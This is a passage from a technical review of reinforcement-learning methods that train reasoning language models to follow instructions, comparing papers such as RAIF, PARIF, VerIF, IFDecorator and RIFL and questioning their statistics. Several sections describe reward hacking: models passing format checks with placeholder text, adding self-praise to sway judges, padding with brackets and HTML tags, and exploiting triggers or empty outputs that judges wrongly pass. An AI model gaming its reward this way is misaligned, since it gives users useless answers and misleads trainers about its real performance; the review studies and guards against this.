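Ren and colleagues conclude that their method maintains general ability. The average score stayed at 52.0, with gains on easier tests such as FOLIO offsetting drops in both AIME scores. Each AIME score averages 30 attempts at 30 problems, so the standard error of a difference could be as high as 2.4 points, and either drop could be due to chance.

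The comparison may also understate how much instruction-following training hurts reasoning. A model trained on the 4,501 math problems alone would probably have improved on AIME, but Ren and colleagues did not report such a run. Their table of reasoning scores leaves out the 8B distilled model, which had the highest IFEval score after training (87.1, up from 79.7). That model's WritingBench score fell from 7.6 to 7.1, the only drop among the four models.

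An example from Ren and colleagues shows that a constraint score can be a poor measure of quality. The user asks for a poem about a curious cat with fewer than 13 sentences and no commas, and adds a reminder to use other punctuation. Ren and colleagues say the trained model's poem follows every requirement. As printed, the poem has no commas, but it also has no full stops, question marks or exclamation marks, which makes it easy to stay under the sentence limit, and it breaks off in the middle of a word.

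### When reasoning only restates the instructions

Better constraint rewards may not help if reasoning makes the model worse at following instructions. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary chat models to think before answering and averaged their scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks. The average fell from 72.6 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 50.6 to 38.8 for the 1.5B version.

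They attribute the loss to shallow reasoning, in which the model briefly summarises the instructions and then answers. The summary can leave out a constraint or miss how the instructions relate to one another. For example, a prompt might ask for a one-sentence reply if a review is positive and a three-paragraph apology if it is negative. A model that restates both rules without deciding which applies may follow the wrong one.

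Another of their experiments suggests that shallowness is only part of the cause. They had each model write its thoughts, then gave it the prompt again with those thoughts and asked for the answer. The thoughts were just as short (about 80 tokens on ComplexBench in both versions), but the three chat models recovered 60% to 67% of the loss. This fits the results of Fu and colleagues, who raised compliance by repeating the constraint at the end of the trace, and of Li and colleagues, who found that models attend less to the constraint after reasoning.

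To encourage more useful reasoning, Qin and colleagues developed a method called RAIF. A response gets +1 for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format and −1 otherwise. The constraint part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{constraints}} = \begin{cases} +2 & \text{if the answer meets every active constraint} \\ \text{share met} & \text{if it meets some} \\ -2 & \text{if it meets none} \end{cases}$$

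The printed formula for the middle case is ambiguous, but it most naturally means a share. Active constraints are those that apply, so the apology's length doesn't count when the review is positive. Programs check hard constraints, and a model gives a true-or-false verdict on soft ones.

With four active constraints, a correctly formatted answer gets a reward of 3 if it meets all four, 1.75 if it meets three, 1.25 if it meets one, and −1 if it meets none. The reward changes most at the ends of this scale, so training strongly favours full compliance and strongly discourages total failure, but distinguishes less between answers that meet only some of the constraints.

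Qin and colleagues added a filter for unhelpful reasoning. For each prompt, they sample some rollouts with reasoning and some with an empty reasoning trace. They keep the prompt only if the best rollout with reasoning scores at least as high as the worst one without it. They say this guarantees that the retained reasoning improves instruction following, but the rule is too lenient for that. If four answers without reasoning score 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 on constraints and four answers with reasoning all score 0.5, the prompt passes even though reasoning made the answers worse.

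RAIF also trains the model to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The imitation is meant to teach it the format and style of deeper reasoning, and to keep its writing coherent when a badly written answer would still earn the constraint reward. Training used about 13,000 constraint prompts and, in the main version, an equal share of math problems.

The average rose by 11.7 points for the 1.5B chat model but by less than one point for each of the three 7B and 8B models. The 7B DeepSeek distillation gained 10.5 points on IFEval but lost 4.8 on ComplexBench and 3.4 on FollowBench, which both test more than simple checkable constraints.

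### Math training without constraint rewards

Qin and colleagues also trained on math alone, a control that Ren and colleagues did not include. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reasons before answering in every row except the first.

| Training | IFEval | ComplexBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, answers directly | 72.8 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| None | 69.5 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
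| Math only | 72.1 | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| Constraints only, with filter and imitation | 72.3 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Math and constraints, with filter and imitation | 70.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| Math and constraints, without either | 63.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

Math training alone recovered most of what the model had lost by reasoning. The full method raised the average another 1.3 points, to less than one point above the untrained model answering directly. Training on constraints alone lowered the average, even though it rewarded the model for following them. Qin and colleagues conclude that math problems develop reasoning that carries over to complicated instructions.

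Their baselines also include DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of the 1.5B DeepSeek distillation that its developers trained further with math rewards. It beat the original on all seven benchmarks, averaging 43.4 against 39.0. Fu and colleagues had found a small loss when they continued math training on the same distilled model, but they tested it on math problems with added constraints. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Math-RLVR generally weakens instruction following.

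The math-only run is an imperfect control because it also lacked the filter and the imitation of DeepSeek-R1. The run with imitation but no filter averaged 72.1, but five of its seven scores are within 0.01 of the full method's, which is unlikely for two separately trained models. The filter's entire apparent benefit comes from the other two benchmarks, mostly from FB-Bench, which tests how models respond to feedback.

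### PARIF: correct answers as a condition of reward

In *PARIF*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that their method improves both instruction following and reasoning. The name refers to the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both abilities. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and the 7B DeepSeek distillation in two stages.

Stage I uses 16,000 general prompts with up to six hard constraints each and no math. For a prompt with m constraints, the reward is

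$$r = \mathrm{Cor}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\, v_i$$

where v is 1 if the answer meets constraint i and 0 otherwise, and λ is the constraint's weight. Cor, which Mu and colleagues call the correctness proxy, comes from the judge model Qwen3-32B. The judge looks for signs of reward hacking from a list that the team compiled with GPT-4o, and Cor is 0 if it finds any. Otherwise Cor is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer solves the original question, with the constraints left out. As with Beam's gate, a string of keywords earns nothing if the judge recognises it.

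The weight λ is 1 − 0.3p, where p is the share of rollouts in the group that meet the constraint. A constraint that 14 of 16 rollouts meet gets a weight of 0.74, and one that only two meet gets 0.96. This shifts training towards constraints the model has not yet mastered, but only slightly, since the weight stays between 0.7 and 1. Mu and colleagues did not test how much the weights contribute.

Stage II has 5,000 general prompts with at least one soft constraint and 5,000 math problems with one hard constraint each. A response now earns a reward only if it meets every constraint and, for a math problem, also gives the right final answer. Olmo 3's mixture does not require a single response to both meet constraints and solve a math problem.

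### Separate credit for the trace and the answer

A model can work out how to obey a constraint in its trace and then write an answer that ignores the plan. To discourage this, Mu and colleagues changed GRPO so that the trace and the answer receive separate advantages, a method they call Decoupled-GRPO. It uses a consistency score, the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer after reading its own trace:

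$$\mathrm{Cons} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} p_t$$

where y is the answer. When they swapped answers between different traces for the same problem, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.75 on AIME 2025, so it does reflect some connection between trace and answer.

The answer's reward is r, as before, and the trace's reward is r multiplied by the consistency score. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, with scores of 0.95 and 0.80:

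| Rollout | Answer reward | Answer advantage | Trace reward | Trace advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, more consistent | 1 | +1 | 0.95 | +1.16 |
| Succeeds, less consistent | 1 | +1 | 0.80 | +0.82 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.99 |

When two rollouts both succeed, training reinforces their answers equally, but it more strongly reinforces the trace that led more predictably to its answer. A failed rollout gets no credit for consistency.

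If all four rollouts succeed, however, the answers receive no training signal and the traces differ only in consistency. GRPO's rescaling magnifies these differences, so scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 produce trace advantages from +1.34 to −1.34. On prompts the model has mastered, training pushes it towards traces that make it more certain of its answer. Mu and colleagues say that the outcome reward keeps the model from simply inflating its consistency, but in these groups the KL penalty and a bonus for varied reasoning would have to do that instead. In their curves, the consistency score rises but does not climb out of control quickly.

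### Did hard reasoning survive?

The table gives the scores that Mu and colleagues measured, including those for two rival versions of the DeepSeek distillation. VerIF's reward combines constraint checkers with a judge model. IFEval and IFBench scores are prompt-level and strict.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 | 31.0 | 74.3 | 67.3 | 7.50 |
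| + PARIF Stage I | 88.9 | 35.0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 7.61 |
| + PARIF Stage II | 89.8 | 39.1 | 74.5 | 65.1 | 7.80 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 58.0 | 10.9 | 54.4 | 37.9 | 5.23 |
| + RAIF | 60.8 | 15.3 | 56.3 | 39.4 | 6.44 |
| + VerIF | 71.9 | 23.8 | 55.6 | 40.4 | 5.48 |
| + PARIF Stage I | 69.0 | 22.5 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 5.58 |
| + PARIF Stage II | 70.7 | 24.5 | 54.0 | 41.7 | 5.80 |

Stage I, which had no math problems, lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME scores by 5.9 and 7.2 points. Its reward required sensible answers, which filtered out reward hacking but did not protect math performance. Stage II returned the AIME 2024 score to its starting level but left the AIME 2025 score 2.2 points below where it started. Across all three models, four of the six AIME scores ended higher than they started and two ended lower, but none of these changes is clearly larger than sampling noise.

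So a single checkpoint kept the reasoning scores on hard math and followed constraints much better. The evidence that reasoning improved is weaker. For Qwen3-8B, Mu and colleagues report a relative gain of 1.58% on a general average that covers code, writing and knowledge as well as math. Nearly all of that gain comes from WritingBench and LiveCodeBench, the latter of which rose by 5.4 points. Code is a form of reasoning, but the result doesn't show an improvement in math.

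Keeping a model's starting scores is also easier than matching a model trained only on math. Stage II trained on 5,000 math problems, but Mu and colleagues didn't do a run with the same amount of training on math alone. They didn't report results on MathIF either, though half of Stage II rewarded exactly what that benchmark tests.

In the second stage, Decoupled-GRPO has a published average of 59.91 over four benchmarks, against 56.36 for ordinary GRPO. But the four scores for ordinary GRPO actually average 58.59, so the advantage is about 1.3 points. Ordinary GRPO did better on IFBench (40.5 against 39.1), and Decoupled-GRPO led on AIME 2024 by 3.3 points, or about one problem. Each method was trained only once, so these results are weak evidence for the more complicated algorithm, Decoupled-GRPO.

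Skipping Stage I gave a slightly higher AIME 2024 score (75.6) but lowered IFBench to 33.3. That version had less total training, so the benefit of the two-stage order remains uncertain.

The results for the DeepSeek distillation, where no method led on every test, raise a similar doubt about PARIF as a whole. VerIF, with a simpler reward, came within about two points of PARIF on all four constraint and math tests. RAIF had the best WritingBench score and the best general average, but its IFEval gain in these tests was only 2.8 points, compared with the 10.5 that Qin and colleagues reported for the same starting model. Different scoring rules or settings may explain part of the gap.

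PARIF preserved math performance better than Light-IF, another reinforcement learning method that Mu and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B. Light-IF reached nearly the same constraint scores (89.4 on IFEval and 40.1 on IFBench) but scored 68.5 on AIME 2024, six points below PARIF. The AIME 2024 score fell much further, from 74.3 to 54.0, when Mu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B to imitate a 235B reasoning model's responses to their prompts.

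PARIF also avoided the narrowing that Wei and colleagues found. The trained Qwen3-8B solved more IFBench prompts than the original model at every number of attempts tested, and more AIME 2025 problems when both had more than eight attempts. The reward for varied reasoning may have helped, and the math problems in Stage II may have too.

Mu and colleagues used a judge to measure how often the model's reasoning went beyond restating the constraints. The rate rose from 63% to 77% for the DeepSeek distillation on IFBench. PARIF therefore seems to have changed how the model reasons about constraints, as Qin and colleagues had hoped to do, without copying traces from a stronger model.

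### Constraints on the reasoning itself

RAIF and PARIF check only the final answer against the user's constraints, so these rewards do not make the trace follow them. PARIF's consistency score also affects the reward for the trace, but if the user bans commas, a trace full of them can still score perfectly if it leads predictably to an answer without any.

Users may sometimes want control over the trace, for example to limit its cost or to read it in their own language. *ReasonIF* tests this with 300 questions in math, science and common-sense reasoning, each with one constraint on the trace. There are six types:

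- reason in a named language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a given disclaimer
- use JSON
- write entirely in capitals
- avoid commas

The word limit differs by model and question source. The researchers set it so that only about 20% of the model's normal traces would be short enough. A model that ignored the limit would therefore score about 20% on this type. In the language prompts, English is one of seven languages drawn at random, so a model that always reasons in English would pass about one in seven.

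The researchers tested six open models on the same questions, applying the constraint either to the trace or to the final answer. On average, 15.6% of traces met the constraint, compared with 57.3% of answers. The best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 25.0% for traces and 78.7% for answers. No model produced a trace that met the JSON or capitals constraint, though GPT-OSS-120B met the JSON constraint in 75% of its answers. Language constraints were the easiest to follow, and DeepSeek-R1 followed them every time.

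So the models usually understand the constraints but don't apply them while reasoning. Compliance was also lower on harder questions. For Qwen3-235B, accuracy and trace compliance had a correlation of 0.86 across question sources, but there were only five sources. Asking the model to reflect over several turns did not easily fix the problem.

*ReasonIF* then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on synthetic traces that followed such constraints. The share of the model's traces that complied rose from 11% to only 27%. On the same benchmark, the constraint-trained model that Wei and colleagues tested gave responses that were both correct and compliant only 17% of the time.

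### Correcting the first mistake in a trace

One simple way to include the trace in the reward is to run the checker on it. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, argue that this gives the model coarse feedback. If a 5,000-token trace contains one forbidden comma, GRPO gives the whole trace a low reward and makes every token in it less likely, including thousands that had nothing to do with the comma. Over many rollouts these errors should tend to cancel out, because the unrelated tokens also appear in traces that pass, but training needs many samples to isolate the token that caused the failure.

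Early in training, many groups may contain no successful response and so provide no signal. If the model complies 13% of the time, about a third of groups of eight would contain no success. For instructions to use JSON or capitals, nearly every group would contain none.

Their alternative corrects the trace where it first goes wrong:

1. The model writes a response.
2. An editor, which can be a program or a language model, finds the first violation and replaces it with the shortest text that fixes it.
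3. The model continues from the corrected text.
4. The editor repeats this until the response complies or the procedure reaches a stopping point.

The model then trains to predict the corrections, using the loss

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y^{*}\mid s)\big]$$

where s is the prompt and text up to the mistake and y* is the correction. The average correction is shorter than two tokens. A KL penalty applies to the text between corrections. If the user asks for reasoning in Chinese and the model begins in English, for example, the editor substitutes a little Chinese at a time until the model carries on in Chinese by itself.

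Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in several ways, three times each, and the table gives the averages. Offline editing uses a fixed set of corrected traces, while online editing keeps correcting new traces from the current model. IMO-AnswerBench tests olympiad-level math.

| Training | ReasonIF compliance | Unseen trace constraints | ReasonIF accuracy | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
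| None | 13 | 2 | 96 | 61 |
| Imitating the whole corrected trace | 40 | 5 | 97 | 61 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 91 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 68 | 95 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 34 | 95 | 59 |

The best evidence for correcting only the mistake is the comparison between offline editing and imitation. Both used the same corrected traces, but offline editing trained only on the corrections and reached 87% compliance, while imitation trained on every token and reached 40%. Imitation plausibly did worse because a few corrected tokens have little influence on a loss averaged over a whole trace.

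The comparison with GRPO is less direct because an editor supplies the text the model should have written, which is far more information than a pass or fail. The 33-point gap therefore doesn't come only from placing the feedback more precisely. GRPO still raised compliance from 13% to 64%, so whole-trace rewards can teach this skill, though less efficiently. Yakovleva and colleagues see the methods as complementary and suggest starting with edits while successes are rare, then using reinforcement learning to improve the answers.

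Online editing produced nearly perfect compliance on familiar constraints but only 34% on unseen ones, where the standard deviation between runs was nine points. Offline editing reached 68% on unseen constraints but lost four points on IMO-AnswerBench. Online editing continually corrects the model's current mistakes, which may overfit it to the six constraint types used in training, much as training on IFEval's 25 types overfit final answers to those types.

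Both accuracy tests left out the constraint on the reasoning trace. They show that the edited models could still solve problems without it, but they don't measure how often the models were right while reasoning in capitals or under a word limit.

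## Adding a language-model judge to the constraint checks

Code can't determine whether a poem is funny, and a check for five paragraphs will pass five paragraphs of placeholder text. Designers therefore add a language model as a judge, either to enforce soft constraints or to reject responses that pass the checks without answering the request. The preference threshold that Pyatkin and colleagues tried and the sigmoid reward in Nemotron-Cascade both added a score for general quality. The judges described here instead mostly answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tone is formal or whether the response does what the user asked.

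A judge also makes mistakes that a word counter doesn't, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit them.

### VerIF: code for hard constraints, a reasoning model for soft ones

In *VerIF*, a team at Tsinghua University first measured how well code and judges detect violations. Each test item had a prompt and two responses, and each method had to pick the response that followed the instructions better. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent.

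| Method | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B judges everything | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B judges everything | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Guessing would score 50%, so a tie between the two responses presumably counts as a failure. The judges did worst on keyword and length constraints, which require counting.

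The team then built about 22,000 training prompts by working backwards from existing responses. A language model read each response and wrote constraints that the response already met, such as a formal tone, and a script set length limits based on the response's length. This makes impossible combinations of constraints rare. The average prompt has 6.2 constraints, and almost 78% of all constraints are soft.

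With H equal to 1 if the code finds every hard constraint met, and S equal to 1 if QwQ-32B finds every soft constraint met, the reward is

$$R = \frac{H + S}{2}$$

A response with the right length or the right tone, but not both, earns a reward of 0.5. A string of keywords that passes the code checks also earns 0.5.

The team trained two models with GRPO. IFEval scores are prompt-level and strict, CFBench covers hard and soft constraints, and Omni-MATH has olympiad-level problems.

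| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 → 84.5 | 59.9 → 75.6 |
| CFBench | 63 → 72 | 66 → 68 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.9 → 22.0 | 16.6 → 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 → 83.4 | 87.0 → 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.4 → 12.4 | 35.0 → 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.4 → 36.0 | 54.3 → 54.8 |

The reasoning model gained 15.7 points on IFEval without a clear loss in math, although training did not reward math answers. Mu and colleagues later measured small gains on AIME for the same model. But the runs were short. The best checkpoint usually came within the first 200 steps, after at most 6,400 prompts. The team also used IFEval to choose the checkpoint, which inflates the IFEval score somewhat.

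In VerIF, Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 14 points to 22.0, whereas it fell by 12 points when Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraint checks alone. Their model started with a good score because it had already been through preference training. The Tülu model in VerIF had not, and even after the gain it scored far below the 39.9 that the finished Tülu 3 got in the same tests.

### What each part of VerIF's reward contributes

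The team repeated the Tülu run with parts of the reward removed or replaced.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF (third turn) | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B judges everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard unrewarded | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard, soft unrewarded | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
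| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Removing the code lowered IFEval from 84.5 to 76.2, but in that run the model got no reward for meeting hard constraints. When the judge also checked those constraints, the model reached 81.7, only 15 prompts behind the full method. This is surprising because the judge had done so badly on hard constraints in the first test. One possible explanation is that many of its mistakes were irregular, so they added noise without consistently rewarding the wrong behaviour.

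Removing the judge lowered the IFEval score to 74.7, even though IFEval contains only hard constraints. The team concludes that code checks alone provide a poor reward for instruction following. A simpler explanation is that the training prompts have few hard constraints, an average of about 1.4 each. Pyatkin and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Tülu model and reached 85.8 with only code checks, but they trained on prompts full of hard constraints, including IFEval's own types. The CFBench score also fell, to four points below the untrained model's, which is better evidence that a model can neglect soft constraints when only hard ones earn a reward.

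The choice of judge mattered about as much as having one. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge instead of QwQ-32B, the IFEval score was only 2.2 points higher than without a judge. The team suggests that Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason at length, struggles to check several soft constraints in one pass.

However, running QwQ-32B on eight GPUs took up about 80% of each training step, so the team trained a 7B model to imitate its verdicts, using about 130,000 examples. Tülu scored 80.0 on IFEval with this smaller judge, compared with 77.1 with the same 7B model without that training. The untrained judge gave higher rewards at the start, as a lenient judge would, but they then grew little.

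### IFDecorator: a judge of the request itself

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, used a judge to check the request as well as the constraints. They also wanted prompts that the model would sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so that GRPO could learn from them. Their loop generates harder prompts in four steps:

1. A language model adds constraints to an existing prompt and updates the checks to match.
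2. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers the new prompt eight times.
3. If between one and four answers pass, the loop keeps the prompt.
4. If more pass, the loop adds further constraints. If none pass, it rewrites the prompt from scratch, since the constraints may contradict one another.

After five rounds and the removal of math, code and reasoning tasks, 3,625 training prompts remained from about 21,000.

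A response earns a reward of 1 if it passes every script, meets every soft criterion and passes a separate intent check, and 0 otherwise. For the intent check, a judge reads the response and the instruction with its strict constraints removed, then decides whether the response fulfils the user's purpose.

This check is useful because a model trained without it can meet every format constraint without answering the question. In one such failure, the user asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative, with a brief explanation. The response had to be all in capitals, with at least two italic passages and fewer than three uses of the letter y. The model answered "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY".

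To count such shortcuts, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions designed to elicit them, for example by showing a placeholder that the model can copy. A program searches each response for known patterns, such as copied placeholders, dummy list entries and pointless repetition. The hacking rate is the share of trap instructions for which the response matches at least one pattern. The reward does not include this rate, so training does not directly teach the model to evade detection.

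The intent check roughly halved the hacking rate, from about 15% to under 8%, though Guo and colleagues don't say which run gave the higher figure. When scripts supplied the whole reward, the rate peaked at about two thirds. A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking, and a 7B judge still reduced it considerably. These counts cover only shortcuts the team had anticipated, so hacking through a new one would not be counted.

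IFEval scores alone would have favored training without the intent check. A run without it scored 90.0%, while the 7B model trained with it scored 83.7%. Some of the extra passes were probably answers that no user would want.

IFDecorator did little measurable harm to Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model in the study. Its IFEval score rose from 83.2 to 85.4 and its MATH-500 score went from 97.2 to 97.0, although MATH-500 is a weak test of hard math when scores are so close to the maximum. Llama 3.1 8B's average over 12 general benchmarks rose by about one point, even though its BBH score dropped from 67.9 to 58.7 and its GSM8K score from 83.7 to 79.3.

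### Precision over Diversity: how many violations a judge misses

VerIF and IFDecorator both combine code with a judge. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, argue that the judge can do more harm than good. They trained four models on each of three versions of VerIF's training data: hard constraints only, soft constraints only, and the full mixture. Qwen3-32B judged the soft constraints, and a response had to meet every constraint to earn a reward. The table gives the average over five instruction-following benchmarks.

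| Model | Untrained | Hard only | Soft only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Hard-only training does about as well as the mixture. The mixture is slightly ahead for two of the four models, and the gap is never more than 0.6 points. The paper makes this claim too, but its abstract makes a stronger one, that hard-only training consistently beats the mixture, which the scores don't support. Matching the mixture is still useful, because hard-only training needs much less data and no judge. Hard-only training also beats soft-only training for all four models, though three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints.

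To explain this, Zeng and colleagues compared several judges with human experts on 200 prompts. Some responses broke a soft constraint, and the table shows what percentage of them each judge caught.

| Judge | All constraints at once | One constraint at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.9 | 54.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.1 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8 | 74.5 |

Qwen3-32B let about four out of five bad responses pass when it checked all the constraints together. Asking about one constraint at a time improved every judge in the table but takes more computation. Programs also missed some violations of hard constraints, catching 81.2% of them.

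Zeng and colleagues say that models exploited the judge's leniency. Their evidence is that soft-only training produced rewards about four points higher than hard-only training but test scores about two points lower. A judge that misses most violations would give high rewards even if the model never learned to fool it, so this comparison does not show reward hacking. Reading the highest-reward responses, as Guo and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

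They also tested how missed violations affect training by randomly adding false passes to the code's verdicts. Performance did not drop with up to 10% of rewards forced to 1, but it declined with more. At the same noise level, training on hard constraints, soft constraints or both gave nearly the same IFEval scores. This is good evidence that unreliable rewards slow learning, but these errors were random, whereas a judge consistently misses certain violations, which a model can learn to exploit.

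Their explanation for why hard-only training carries over to soft constraints is less convincing. After this training, the model attended less to the constraint and more to the request, which they interpret as a sign that it had internalised how to follow instructions. But Li and colleagues had associated a similar drop in attention with worse instruction following, so a change in attention alone can't show whether their explanation is right.

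Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping the judge but allowing at most one soft constraint per prompt. They also filter out prompts on which the model never earned a reward during a trial run. With both changes, the 7B model averaged 64.8, compared with 57.3 for the unfiltered mixture. The filter accounted for 11.2 points of the 13.2-point gain over the untrained model, and limiting soft constraints accounted for 2.1. The filter probably helps more by filling the batches with prompts the model can learn from than by making the judge's verdicts more precise.

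The 7B model's GSM8K score was almost unchanged at 92.3. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 15.3 for Pyatkin and colleagues' method, but the comparison is unfair because that run started from a base model.

### Why the two results differ

Removing the judge lowered VerIF's IFEval score by nearly ten points, while Zeng and colleagues left out soft constraints and saw no drop on average. Both teams used the same source of prompts, but VerIF's run without a judge kept the soft constraints in the prompts and gave no reward for meeting them. Much of its training used prompts with little or nothing for the code to check. Zeng and colleagues trained on a subset in which every constraint had a checker.

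They also trained for longer, with 600 steps of 128 prompts each, or 76,800 in total. They state that the hard-only subset holds 22.3% of the data, which would make this about 16 passes over it. In VerIF, that figure is the share of constraints, not prompts, so it is unclear how they built the subset. VerIF's best checkpoints came after fewer than a tenth as many prompts, which left less time for a weak signal to have an effect.

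The judge was worse in the second study. Zeng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B caught 33% of violations of soft constraints and Qwen3-32B caught 21%, which would make soft constraints less valuable in their mixture. VerIF's result with Qwen2.5-72B also suggests that a weaker judge can remove most of the benefit on IFEval.

How each team combined the verdicts probably widened the gap. VerIF averages them, so the model can learn about soft constraints even when every rollout breaks a hard one, which isn't possible with the all-or-nothing reward that Zeng and colleagues used. The starting models also differed. Tülu 3 SFT had not been through preference training, so it may have had more to learn from a judge than the finished chat models that Zeng and colleagues used.

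The tests are not directly comparable either. VerIF reports a CFBench score of 74 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Zeng and colleagues report 44 for the same model on what both describe as the same measure. Within each study, though, the CFBench results broadly favor the mixture, which beat code alone by 13 points in VerIF and beat or tied hard-only training for all four of Zeng and colleagues' models. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about hard constraints, and neither finds that leaving out the judge helps with soft ones.

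To identify the cause, a team could train the same starting model on each version of the data with each judge, keeping the reward formula and the number of steps fixed.

### RIFL: training the judge before the model

Another response to a poor judge is to improve it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Meta, introduced a benchmark of 1,645 expert-written prompts, each with a rubric, or list of yes-or-no criteria. It also describes RIFL, a training method in which a judge applies rubrics that another model wrote.

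He et al. had expert annotators apply rubrics to model responses and explain each verdict. They fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick as a judge on about 5,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding the judge for agreeing with the experts. Agreement, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after fine-tuning and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test.

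After training with this judge, Llama 4 Maverick improved from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF and from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Its IFEval score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0. The RIFL paper reports no math or reasoning scores, so it doesn't show whether the training weakens those abilities.

They compared three ways to turn the judge's verdicts into a reward. Giving a reward of 1 only when a response met every criterion led to a score of 58.1 on AdvancedIF, and rewarding the share of criteria met led to 53.6. The paper reports an average of 55.7 for an equal blend of the two, but the blend's three category scores average 52.8, which would put it last. The all-or-nothing reward comes out ahead with either figure, as it did for Beam. It also matches the test most closely, because AdvancedIF gives credit only when a response meets every criterion.

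In early runs, the model also learned to influence the judge by adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. He et al. therefore added two criteria to every rubric, requiring the response to be free of odd material, such as long self-evaluation, and to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end.

He and colleagues test this change with examples. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, the model trained without the extra criteria followed each joke with a note explaining which requirements it met, then kept revising the set. The model trained with the criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The researchers say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give no hacking rates for either model.

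A second example compares the trained judge with the original one. The user asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. Under the original judge, the model wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation marks and rewrote it several times in the same response. Under the trained judge, it wrote one clean invitation, which He and colleagues present as the better result. This invitation is far more useful to a parent, but it has ten exclamation marks. A short program would have caught the mistake, which is a good reason to leave counting to code even when the judge is well trained.

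### Which mistakes a model learns to exploit

A judge that misses some violations at random mostly slows training down, but the model can learn to exploit mistakes that it can trigger on purpose. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, describes a case in which the word "python" triggered a false pass and the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another case, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it raised the expected reward too little.

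Self-praise is an easy trigger for a model to find, since it takes one sentence and works on any prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it with flattery and excessive length as a typical exploit of judges. Cruder tricks can also work. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5B judge scored answers to GSM8K problems and was given the correct answers. The model being trained learned to inflate the judge's scores with surplus brackets and HTML tags, and the scores kept rising after test accuracy had peaked. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, though it had not stopped the hacking in IFDecorator.

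A judge can't be relied on to reject empty answers, either. *Checking the Checkers* covers one study in which a yes-or-no judge provided the reward for answers to MATH problems. Five of ten training runs collapsed, and 88% of the false passes were empty outputs.

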